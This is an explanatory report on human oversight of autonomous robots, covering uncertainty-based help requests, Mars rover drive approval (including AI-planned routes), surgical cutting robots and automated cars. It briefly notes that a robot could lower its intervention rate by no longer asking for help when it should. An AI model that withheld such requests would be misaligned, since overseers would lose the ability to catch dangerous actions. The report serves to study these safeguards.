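The technician in the milling cell can watch the arm's whole path once at low speed before approving it. A *vision-language-action model* instead produces motor commands from camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", often a short sequence at a time. If the cup is a little further to the left, the commands change, so there is no fixed path to watch in advance. Someone who approves the instruction is approving a goal, and the robot may then make movements that nobody has seen before.

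Errors can also build up. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained to copy demonstrations drifts slightly off course, reaches a situation that no demonstration covered, and may then have no good action to take.

Such models may also fail to hold still when they should. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a safety dataset, contains scenes in which the safe response is to stay still, for example because of a hand, a fire or an electrical hazard. Eight models, including OpenVLA and several versions of π₀, predicted movement in 95.67% to 100% of the scenes. The criterion was strict, since a single value above 0.01 at any predicted time step counted as unsafe, so small movements counted as much as large ones. But strictness alone can't explain the result, because safety training cut another model's rate from 98.92% to 9.67% under the same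 criterion. That model still predicted movement in 18% of the scenes with a risk of something falling. A model that never moved would score perfectly, so these rates mean little without a check that the robot can still do its ordinary work.

### How a robot can ask before it acts

If a person can't preview every movement, the robot's software can pick out the ones that need a human decision. In older methods, the person picked them out. HG-DAgger, from 2019, required a human expert to watch the robot all the time and take over when it went wrong. Each takeover supplied training data.

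*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the robot two triggers for requesting help. The *novelty* trigger compares the movements proposed by several copies of the control model, trained on different samples of the demonstrations. Their proposals differ more in unfamiliar situations, and the robot requests help when they differ too much. The *risk* trigger uses a separate estimate of the robot's chance of completing its task from its current state, and the robot requests help when that chance is too low. The robot takes back control once its own proposals are close to the human's actions and the risk has fallen.

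The two triggers detect different problems. A robot may have seen many demonstrations of threading a cable through a narrow gap, making the situation familiar, and still be likely to drop the cable.

In a study with ten participants, each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance in the game by 58% and the robots' performance by 80% compared with the next best method. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and a simulated robot can wait for help without falling over or hurting anyone.

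Newer methods read the uncertainty from the model's own output. Some vision-language-action models produce movements as *tokens*, numbered units like the pieces of words in a chatbot's answer. For each token the model computes a probability for every possible value. One measure of how widely these probabilities spread is the *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of value *i*. If a model gives two values a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 97% and 3%, the entropy is about 0.19 bits.

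High entropy can be harmless, as when a cup has two equally good places to grip and the model splits its probability between them. A model can also be confident and wrong. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, therefore trained a small second model to predict from these signals when the robot needs help. Tracking uncertainty from token to token worked much better than reducing it to a single score for the whole sequence.

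### Setting the threshold

Whatever the signal, somebody has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. The raw score isn't enough to set that threshold, because a model that gives an action 90% may be right only 70% of the time. *Calibration* means comparing the scores with what happened and setting the threshold accordingly.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot that chooses its next step from a list written by a language model can decide when to ask a person. The researchers first collected scenarios in which people had marked the correct step. For each scenario they computed an error score, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct step. If there are 99 scenarios and the designer accepts a 10% chance of excluding the correct step, the method uses the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.8, the robot keeps every option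 with a probability of at least 0.2. When only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person. For example, if the options have probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, two remain and the robot asks.

The correct step will then be among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, on average, provided that the new situations resemble the 99 old ones. This guarantee doesn't apply if thresholds set in a tidy laboratory kitchen are used in a home with a toddler, and the thresholds must be recalibrated whenever the model is updated.

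ThriftyDAgger's thresholds were instead meant to keep requests for human help within a budget. A designer who wants the human to handle 5% of situations sets each threshold so that 5% of past situations exceed it. With two triggers that never coincide, the total could reach 10%. This controls how busy the human is, but the budget stays the same whether the robot is in a safe building or a dangerous one, where it needs more help.

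The *intervention rate* is also a limited measure of safety. It is the share of actions or of operating time in which a person steps in, depending on the study. Suppose that a robot performs 1,000 actions, 20 of which would cause damage, and requests help with 50. The intervention rate is 5% whether those 50 include 18 of the dangerous actions or only five, but the robot performs two dangerous actions without help in the first case and 15 in the second. A falling rate may therefore mean that the robot has become more competent, or that it has stopped asking for help when it should. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding help the robot needs can undermine safety. A useful report would give the number of missed dangerous actions alongside the rate.

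Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call interventions triggered by uncertainty "immature" in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robots that handle objects. General-purpose AI models also struggle to judge when a human should step in. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests them on 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences, and distinguishes cases where the robot can recover by itself from those that need a person. The best of its reference models, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete decision right in 56.1% of the scenes and 61.5% of the sequences.

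A robot that asks a person what to do also needs a safe way to wait for the answer. An arm above a table can hold its position while somebody reads the question, and a robotaxi that asks a remote person can often wait at the kerb. A humanoid halfway down a flight of stairs has to keep balancing until the answer comes. If the answer comes too late, engineers can train the model on the mistake or restore an older version, but Luo and colleagues point out that "rolling back software does not repair a damaged object."

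### Finding the last useful moment

A robot that is about to ask for help or step in itself needs some idea of how much time is left. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether AI models can estimate this. The researchers used a video generator to turn injury reports from American hospital emergency departments into realistic clips of five to ten seconds. The clips were meant to show safe situations turning dangerous, though many contain no realistic injury. The researchers then asked models for the last moment at which an intervention could have prevented the injury, which is close to this report's point of no return.

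Five people labelled each clip. The researchers kept a clip only if at least 60% of the labellers agreed and the standard deviation of their chosen times was below one second. Of the 287 remaining clips, 94 showed a realistic injury and 193 did not, although some of those 193 looked alarming.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human ones by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second. Gemini also tended to pick an earlier moment than GPT-5. Models were generally worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 40 percentage points in GPT-5's case. Small, fast models generally scored lower than large ones across the tests, which is a problem because robots need quick answers. The tests used the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

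An error of 0.75 seconds is large for this purpose, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. The average error and the share of answers within half a second also treat early and late answers alike, although only an early answer leaves time to act. Gemini's tendency to answer earlier than GPT-5 is therefore an advantage. The researchers probably removed some of the hardest cases when they dropped the clips on which people disagreed.

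The last moment at which a robot can usefully intervene also depends on how quickly it can act. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts the last possible intervention at 3.5 seconds into the video. If the model needed half a second to answer and the robot another 1.5 seconds to reach the child, the model would have to recognise the danger by 1.5 seconds into the video, when the child may only be crawling across the room. A model that answers questions about a finished clip has an advantage because the clip shows where the child ends up.

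Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens. But the company says the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and does not present the models as a replacement for safety equipment. A safety rating requires evidence of how rarely a function fails. Doosan Robotics publishes a failure rate for its protective stop, but nobody has shown anything comparable for a large learned model.

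Such a model could still be useful alongside a rated scanner. If it detects someone walking towards a humanoid, the robot can put down its tote and start to crouch while the person is still several metres away. A false alarm interrupts work for a few seconds, and if the model misses the person, the scanner still triggers the stop.

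## Mars rovers: approving a drive that cannot be interrupted

A Mars rover can wait for a human decision more easily than a humanoid on a staircase, because it stands on six wheels and stays upright when its motors stop. But its operators are on Earth. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operate Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, and they exercise nearly all their control before a drive begins.

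### How far the rover gets before a stop command arrives

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). A person who wanted to stop the rover because of something in a camera image would have to wait for the image to arrive and then for the command to travel back, which takes roughly 8 to 48 minutes even if they decide instantly.

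Perseverance is very slow, which helps. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a month in 2022 when engineers drove the rover as far as they could, and gives its top speed as 4.2 centimetres per second, or about 150 metres per hour. Its average speed is lower, at about 93 metres per hour over nearly 32 kilometres of autonomous driving, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

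| | Shortest delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Signal time, one way | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Distance driven while a stop command travels, at top speed | 10 m | 60 m |
| Distance driven while an image and a stop command travel, at top speed | 20 m | 121 m |
| The same, at average speed | 12 m | 74 m |

These distances assume a continuous communication link, which Perseverance doesn't have. It generally has to stand still to communicate with Earth or a relay orbiter, so planners must either interrupt the drive for a communication pass or cancel the pass. In the 2022 campaign, they often cancelled passes.

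The wait for the next pass can therefore matter much more than the signal's travel time. On its longest one-day drive, in June 2025, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). If something had gone wrong after ten minutes, with no pass during the drive, the rover could have driven nearly 400 metres further before anyone on Earth found out.

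### From one drive to the next

Planning starts with the report on the previous drive. The rover sends records of any faults and pictures of the ground around its wheels and in the direction it will probably go next. An analyst checks whether the drive ended early, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether any hazards are close, and then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for further driving. The 2022 campaign lasted 31 *sols*, or Martian days, which are about 40 minutes longer than Earth days. The analysts gave only one No-Go during the campaign, after a software bug had reset the rover's computer during a drive.

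The rover planners then draw a route on a map of the terrain, and their software turns the drawing into commands. For up to 30 metres they usually choose the exact path themselves, using a three-dimensional model built from the rover's latest pictures. Beyond that, they set waypoints about every 120 metres and leave the path between them to the rover's navigation software, AutoNav. They also mark *keep-out zones* around dangers that AutoNav can't recognise, such as possible sand traps.

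Before sending the plan, the planners simulate the drive and look at the result. Other programs estimate how long it will take and check that the commands fit together. NASA's Deep Space Network, a group of large radio antennas, then transmits the plan. The rover carries it out and sends back the report for the next round of planning.

The planners can even approve a drive without knowing where it will start. In April 2022 the results of each drive were arriving after the day's planning shift had ended, so the planners sent the previous route again with extra waypoints at the end. The rover used a stored counter to resume at the segment it had reached. It drove 699.9 metres over three sols this way, while the planners never knew exactly what had happened the day before. They approved a corridor and a set of rules for staying inside it, much as someone who approves a humanoid's instruction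 approves a goal rather than each movement.

More of the detailed planning is now done on the rover. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes an onboard planner that makes some scheduling decisions to save time and energy.

### The drives that an AI model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that can analyse images as well as text. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the demonstration.

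Claude received high-resolution pictures from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the terrain. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers also supplied material from their years of driving rovers. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, wrote the commands in the rover's command language, and criticised and revised its own work.

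The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to JPL, this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Such a test can reveal a faulty command or a turn that takes the rover too close to a known rock, but it can't reveal a patch of soft sand that is missing from the terrain data.

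Anthropic's account describes one correction to the route, which JPL's doesn't mention, at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The rover's ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude had not seen these pictures, which seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

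Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* points out that AutoNav was still choosing the detailed path and departed slightly from the planned route.

The two drives succeeded with engineers correcting the plan and AutoNav steering around obstacles, so they can't show how safe the model's routes would be without that help. The correction at the ripples is probably more informative than the distance driven, because it shows that human review was still useful. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time, but the company has an obvious interest in that number, and neither account gives a measured comparison.

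Saving time matters to the team, though. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the group that drives the rover and operates its arm and drill between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, the project replaced only 40% of them. An AI planner could reduce the workload of the people who remain, but the review is useful only if they still have time to do it properly.

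### Limits instead of a stop button

During a drive, the rover's software has to do the job of a person with a stop button. AutoNav builds a height map of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images. It then ranks about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, by factors such as travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

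The software then runs a more demanding check on the few top-ranked paths. It estimates the lowest and highest position each wheel could take on the terrain, and uses the worst cases to judge whether the path is safe (*Machine Learning for Mars Exploration*, 2021). If none of these paths passes, the software works through the rest of the list.

The rover stops if it finds no safe path. This happened on sol 385, the third day of a weekend plan. The route led between two craters, and the planners had marked keep-out zones on both sides. After about 470 metres of driving under the plan, the rover's position estimate was so uncertain that AutoNav could not guarantee staying out of the zones. The rover drove only 14 metres that day and then waited for new instructions, which the planners had expected and accepted.

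A height map can't show whether the ground is firm, however. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that wheel slip and soft soil can spoil a drive even where the shape of the terrain looks fine, and proposes adding a learned estimate of how easily the rover can cross the ground. Perseverance handles this danger by measuring slip as it drives. If the wheels have rolled a distance *w* and the rover has moved a distance *d*, the slip is

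s = 1 − d/w

The rover calculates slip by comparing how far its wheels have rolled with how far it has travelled. It gets the first distance from the wheel motors and the second from *visual odometry*, which tracks rocks and other features from one camera image to the next. At a slip of 50%, the wheels roll two metres for every metre of progress. If the slip exceeds a limit that the engineers have set, the rover halts automatically.

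In autumn 2024 this happened repeatedly on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees at the crater's rim, even though the planners had raised the slip limit above 50%. They eventually got the rover up by trying firmer ground and driving sideways and backwards. In another sandy area, slip exceeded 94%, so a metre of rolling moved the rover less than six centimetres, and the scientists gave up on the rocks they had wanted to reach.

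Visual odometry also needs visible features to track. Late in 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground with so few features that the method failed 34 times, stopping two drives. For the third drive, the planners switched off the rule that halts the rover after such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have rolled 20 metres without progress, and because the ground had proved firm.

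At top speed, the rover's wheels roll 20 metres in about eight minutes, which is also the time an image takes to reach Earth and a command to return when Mars is at its closest. Even with a permanent connection, an engineer who needed a few seconds to think would send the command too late to stop the rover within those 20 metres. The rover therefore has to apply the limit itself.

People still choose the limits, so an onboard stop carries out an earlier human decision, which can be too cautious. AutoNav originally would not drive on slopes above 16 degrees. That limit, together with denser rocks, kept planners from using it at all for two months in 2024. Engineers ran many simulated drives before they relaxed such limits in a software update. Some of the new features stayed off for months after the update because the test rover on Earth had lost several motors to another experiment and couldn't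 drive properly.

### Two rovers in the sand

An accident in April 2005 strongly influenced the current slip checks. Opportunity, an earlier and smaller NASA rover, was crossing a plain of low sand ripples when its wheels dug into a ripple. It was driving without visual odometry and measured its progress by wheel turns, so the wheels kept turning and sank deeper.

Engineers practised the escape with a test rover on Earth and then moved Opportunity a few centimetres at a time. It got free on 4 June, after more than five weeks. Software for measuring slip, called visual odometry, already existed, but it ran slowly on the rover's 20-megahertz processor, and the planners had used it sparingly. After the accident they added slip checks to long drives. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, uses the same method. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes checks about every ten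 metres in Curiosity's autonomous mode. Perseverance has used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving.

In spring 2009 Opportunity's twin, Spirit, broke through a crust into loose sand. One of its six wheels had already failed. Engineers again spent months on tests before trying to drive it out. Spirit could still receive commands and turn most of its wheels, but early in 2010 NASA gave up trying to free it. The stuck rover could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and NASA last heard from it on 22 March 2010.

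The two entrapments began in much the same way. Engineers freed Opportunity after five weeks, but Spirit became permanently stuck during an ordinary approved drive, and they needed months to establish that no further command would help. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed the sand hidden under the crust. Slip checks have a similar weakness, because slip is fairly easy to measure once it has started but very hard to predict from images. A slip limit can stop the wheels from digging deeper, but the rover may already be stuck by then.

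### Why the same review would not work on a road

Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, so its record supports human review before execution mostly in combination with onboard checks. That record also depends on conditions that may partly hold when a surgeon approves a robot's cutting plan but do not hold for a car on a public road.

The most obvious difference between a Mars rover and a robotaxi is speed. A robotaxi's connection to its remote staff is much faster than a link to Mars, but a car at 50 km/h also moves about 330 times as fast as Perseverance and covers the rover's longest daily drive in half a minute.

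The ground on Mars also hardly changes between the picture and the drive, so planners can rely on a boulder they marked on Monday still being there on Tuesday. But a street that was empty when a passenger approved a car trip may have a child in it when the car arrives. Several more hours of planning would not help, because the danger did not exist yet.

When Perseverance finds no safe path, it can usually stay where it is all weekend, and the mission loses some driving time. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, so a rule that halts the vehicle whenever its software has low confidence is much less attractive on a road.

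A route planner on Earth can take an hour to reconsider a waypoint while the rover stands still. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), a small experiment, gives some idea of how AI models perform without that time. Four general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The car could keep moving while a model was still thinking, so the model had to correct its steering before the car reached the next cone. Each model had up to three attempts, and only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. No other attempt got past the halfway point, including those by Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model from the family that planned the rover's route. With so few attempts, the ranking of the models means little, and the results also depended on how the researchers presented the task.

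## Bone-cutting robots: approving a cut that cannot be reversed

A bone hardly changes between imaging and surgery, so a surgeon can check a cutting robot's whole path in advance. The surgeon also stands next to the robot and can stop it within a second or so. But removed bone does not grow back into its old shape, so the surgeon has to catch the error or stop the robot before the cutter reaches the wrong place.

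In a hip or knee replacement, a surgeon removes the worn surfaces of the joint and fits an implant of metal and plastic. The bone needs the right shape to hold the implant at the right angle. ROBODOC, which surgeons first used in 1992, cuts that shape with a rotating milling cutter under its own control. Its maker became THINK Surgical in 2014 and renamed the robot TSolution One, according to *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017).

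### From the scan to the finished cut

Before a knee replacement with TSolution One, the patient has a CT scan, which the planning software turns into a 3D model of the bones. The surgeon spends 15 to 20 minutes choosing an implant and positioning a virtual copy of it on the model, so that the hip, knee and ankle will line up. The approved plan then goes to the robot.

In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the knee and fixes the leg rigidly to the robot with one pin through the thighbone and another through the shinbone. The surgeon then touches landmarks on both bones with a probe, and the computer uses these points to match the plan to the patient, a step called *registration*. After verifying the match, the surgeon starts the cutter, which shapes both bones while water cools them and washes away debris. The surgeon then tries out the implant, balances the ligaments and cements the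 parts in place.

| Step | Errors a person can catch | Errors that can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Blurred images, the wrong leg | Slight movement of the leg during the scan |
| Plan | An implant of the wrong size or at the wrong angle | A position that looks right on screen but leaves a ligament too tight |
| Approval | Another patient's file, the wrong side | Whatever the surgeon overlooked while planning |
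| Fixing the bone | A loose pin, a knee outside the robot's reach | A pin that holds at first and slips during milling |
| Registration | Too few points, or points in the wrong places | A match that fits the points but is slightly rotated |
| Verification | A gap of several millimetres at a point the surgeon touches | Small errors, and errors elsewhere on the bone |
| Milling | Movement of the bone, soft tissue near the cutter | Damage done before anyone reacts |
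| Inspection | An implant that does not fit, a knee that does not straighten | A slight tilt that only a later X-ray reveals |

Unlike an instruction to a humanoid, the approved plan fixes the exact shape of the result, but where that shape will lie in the patient's leg depends on the registration.

### Matching the plan to the bone

Early ROBODOC patients needed metal pins in the bone before the scan, so that the robot could find the same pins again during the operation. Since 2000 the manufacturer has offered a method without them, in which the computer fits the probe's points to the surface of the scanned bone. In general terms, such a program looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimise

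E = Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

where pᵢ is a point that the surgeon touched and qᵢ is the nearest point on the model's surface. The program usually starts with a rough guess, finds the nearest surface points, improves *R* and *t*, and repeats this until the result stops changing.

A small *E* means the touched points lie close to the model, but the match can still be wrong. Points on a perfectly round shaft, for example, would fit equally well however far the computer turned the bone around its long axis, so the surgeon also needs points on distinctive bumps and edges. The probe also has to reach the bone, because a CT scan shows bone much better than the cartilage on top of it. If the probe stops on cartilage two millimetres thick, the points lie two millimetres too far out.

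To check the match, the surgeon can touch more points and see how far they are from the model. If the match places one side of the knee one millimetre too high relative to the other side, 50 millimetres away, the cut tilts by about 1.1 degrees. At 2.6 millimetres the tilt reaches three degrees, and Liow and colleagues count a leg as misaligned beyond that limit.

Simulating the cut beforehand, as JPL does with rover drives, would not reveal a registration error if the simulation used the same wrong position for the bone.

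### Stopping the cutter

Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a summary of a regulatory filing, describes a hand-held control with a mechanical stop button that the surgeon has during milling. The surgeon must be ready to press it because TSolution One cannot tell one kind of tissue from another. According to Liow and colleagues, the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot before it does damage.

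If the cutter advances at 10 millimetres per second and the surgeon needs one second to notice a problem and press the button, the cutter travels a centimetre in that time, which is enough to go through many tendons. Watching closely helps mainly if the surgeon can see where the cutter is about to go.

A bone-motion monitor checks whether the bone has moved since registration. The robot follows its plan relative to the bone's position at registration, so if the bone slips by three millimetres, every later cut is three millimetres off. A sensor attached to the bone can detect the slip sooner than a person could see it. *Advanced surgical tool*, a review of surgical robots, describes a movement protection program that suspends the operation and sounds an alarm. The monitor cannot detect a registration that was wrong from the start, because in that case the bone has not moved.

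ROBODOC also measures the force on its cutter and stops if the force is too high. This can help when the cutter meets a metal instrument or unexpectedly hard bone. It protects muscle less well, because muscle offers little resistance to a fast cutter.

### Finishing the operation after a stop

When a bone cutter stops partway, the surgeon still has a partly shaped bone and an anaesthetised patient. If the bone has slipped, the surgeon can register it again and let the robot continue. Some of the original landmarks may be gone by then, so TSolution One uses recovery markers on the bone. Innolitics says these markers maintain the registration. New measurements from them let the computer work out how the bone has moved without relying on surfaces the cutter has already changed.

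The surgeon can also finish by hand, which surgeons call *conversion*. This is easy before the first cut but can be harder afterwards, because manual cutting guides rest on bone surfaces that the robot may have partly removed.

Liow and colleagues aborted the robotic procedure in 10% of their patients in Singapore, and they cite a rate of 22% elsewhere. Many aborted procedures began with a workspace error, in which the robot registers the knee as outside the cutter's working range. They also report that 3.2% of their patients needed early revision surgery because of technical errors after an abandoned robotic procedure. One patient's shinbone implant sat too far to the outer side, and surgeons revised it 20 months later. The percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, so the 3.2% was probably this one person. The case still shows that switching to manual surgery does not necessarily return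 the patient to the point where manual surgery would have started.

Interruptions also take time. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 146 mention a delay and 71 mention conversion to manual surgery. The delays averaged 17.9 minutes, and the longest was an hour. No report describes a cancelled operation. These numbers cannot be used to calculate the risk per operation, because they include only reported problems. Many of those problems were hardware faults such as broken handles.

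### When the surgeon moves the tool

Mako, a robot made by the American company Stryker, also uses a plan based on a CT scan, but the surgeon moves the cutting tool. The tool sits on a robot arm that gives way easily inside the planned region and pushes back at its edge. The cut advances only while the surgeon keeps pushing the saw forward.

This arrangement should make it easier to avoid soft tissue, since the surgeon can slow down as soon as something looks or feels wrong. It offers less protection against a bad registration, in which the computer has matched the plan to the wrong position. The arm then enforces a boundary in the wrong place, and the surgeon may trust that boundary.

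Most knee robots now leave the surgeon in charge of the movement. *Robotic Total Knee Arthroplasty* compares seven systems and classes only TSolution One as "active" and the other six, including Mako, as "semi-active". Mako shortened operations in some of the studies the paper lists and lengthened them in others, with complication rates equal to or lower than those of conventional surgery.

### The German hip trial

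The most informative early test of an active robot was a randomised trial in Germany. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) assigned 154 patients to hip replacement by hand (80 patients) or with ROBODOC (74). The system failed in 13 (18%) of the robotic operations, and the surgeons had to finish by hand.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
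| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the implant's stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocated hips | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Revisions for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot placed the implants more accurately, but its patients had more serious complications. Their pain and function scores were partly better in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by two years. Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on muscle damage. In every revision operation, surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking.

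Approving an accurate plan does not guarantee a safe operation. The surgeon had approved a shape for the bone, but the plan did not include the muscles around it, so the robot could follow the plan very closely while the operation injured the patient.

One weakness of the trial is that the robotic group in the table leaves out the 13 converted patients, so it no longer includes everyone randomly assigned to the robot. This does not explain the higher dislocation rate, because even if none of those 13 patients had dislocated a hip, the rate would have been 11 of 74, or 15%, compared with 4% after manual surgery. A more serious weakness is that the trial took place at one centre with two surgeons, who reached the hip from the front and side, as *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes* records. The damage may have come partly from how they made room for the robot. Only patients with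 symptoms had revision surgery, so the ruptured tendons do not show how common the injury was among the others.

Other studies of ROBODOC were more favourable. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* compared the gait of 25 robotic and 25 conventional patients after six months. Neither group walked normally, but the loss of sideways hip movement did not differ significantly between them. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A 2025 review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, notes that three ROBODOC studies reported thighbone fractures during manual operations, including five in one trial. Manual surgery, in which surgeons hammer a rasp into the bone, also does irreversible damage.

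### Newer evidence on hips and knees

Before TSolution One's knee application reached the American market, five surgeons tested it in a trial with 115 patients, all of whom stayed in the study, according to Becker's Spine Review. Full retention makes the results more trustworthy, since no patients with bad outcomes could drop out unnoticed. But retention is not a measure of safety, and 115 patients are too few to reveal rare injuries. More than half of trials this size would include no case of a complication that affects one patient in 200.

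The FDA (2020) later cleared a version of the system as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, a standard that does not require proof that patients recover better than after manual surgery. In Singapore, Liow and colleagues found no misaligned legs after robotic knee replacement, compared with 19.4% after conventional surgery. Two years later, the robotic patients scored higher on some measures of general health and vitality, but their knees did not work significantly better.

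For hips, the 2026 *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* concludes, with 93% of delegates agreeing, that robots place implants more precisely but do not significantly reduce dislocations. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a systematic review from October 2026, gives more weight to an analysis of over 16,000 matched patients, in which 0.09% of robotic patients returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of manual patients, a difference of three per thousand. Matching cannot rule out that hospitals with robots also had more experienced surgeons or healthier patients, so the experts' caution seems justified. Both publications cover robotic hip surgery as a whole, and their findings do not show that an autonomous milling cutter is as safe as a tool in the surgeon's hand.

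### Removing a gallbladder without a fixed plan

Bone cuts suit advance approval because bone is rigid. Soft tissue stretches and slides when an instrument touches it, so a robot operating on it has to adjust its movements as it works. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot completed its part of the operation on all eight without a person taking over.

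That part had 17 steps. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on each of two tubes, and cut each tube between the clips. In a patient, the clips keep bile and blood from leaking out. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, one AI model chose the next step every three seconds, and another turned that step into about two seconds of movement. The first model could also output a correction, such as moving an arm to the right.

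ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per operation. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows one case in which the clip applier was about to close on both tubes and the first model redirected it to one. Such a correction could not have undone a cut through the wrong tube.

The robot still paused for people to load new clips and change the instruments. They could override it by voice or touchscreen. In a preliminary comparison, the robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon.

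The experiment does not support the broad claim made by Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, who compared the system to a robot that learns "to navigate any road, in any condition", according to The Robot Report. The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a robot that failed that often would succeed eight times in a row in one series out of 20. The organs also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The researchers tried red dye as a substitute for blood, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut artery.

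The way the team prepared the organs may also have made the task easier. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the training data, people first exposed the two tubes by hand and a third robot arm then held the tissue still. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as crossed tubes. If the eight test organs went through the same selection, the robot was never tested on the anatomy in which a surgeon is most likely to cut the wrong tube.

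In a small experiment reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a learned model controlled two robot arms as they removed the appendix from live rabbits. The surgeon told the model when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it, and could take over at any time. This was necessary because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier test on a dead rabbit, the software had typically jumped to the final phase, the cut, within about 11 seconds.

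The model could switch on the electric cutting current only if several conditions held, including two requests in a row, a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and a human operator's permission. It completed three of the four operations, and all four rabbits survived the following week without visible abnormalities. In the other operation, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot as the surgeon handed over control, before any of the model's commands had affected the tissue. The surgeon finished by hand and, because the robot had not yet cut the appendix, was in a much better position than a surgeon who has to take over when a bone is half milled.

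## Cars with a person at the wheel: the Tempe crash and the ten-second handover

Someone who takes over from an automated car usually has to do so while it is moving, whereas the surgeon in the rabbit experiment took over from a robot that had already stopped. At motorway speed, the car travels more than 30 metres for every second the person spends working out what is happening.

The time a person has to respond depends on what they were supposed to be doing beforehand. The operator of a test car must watch the road throughout, but the driver of a Level 3 car may look away until the car issues a takeover request.

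### What the car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. An automated driving system that Uber was developing had been driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, for the previous 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat at the wheel as the operator.

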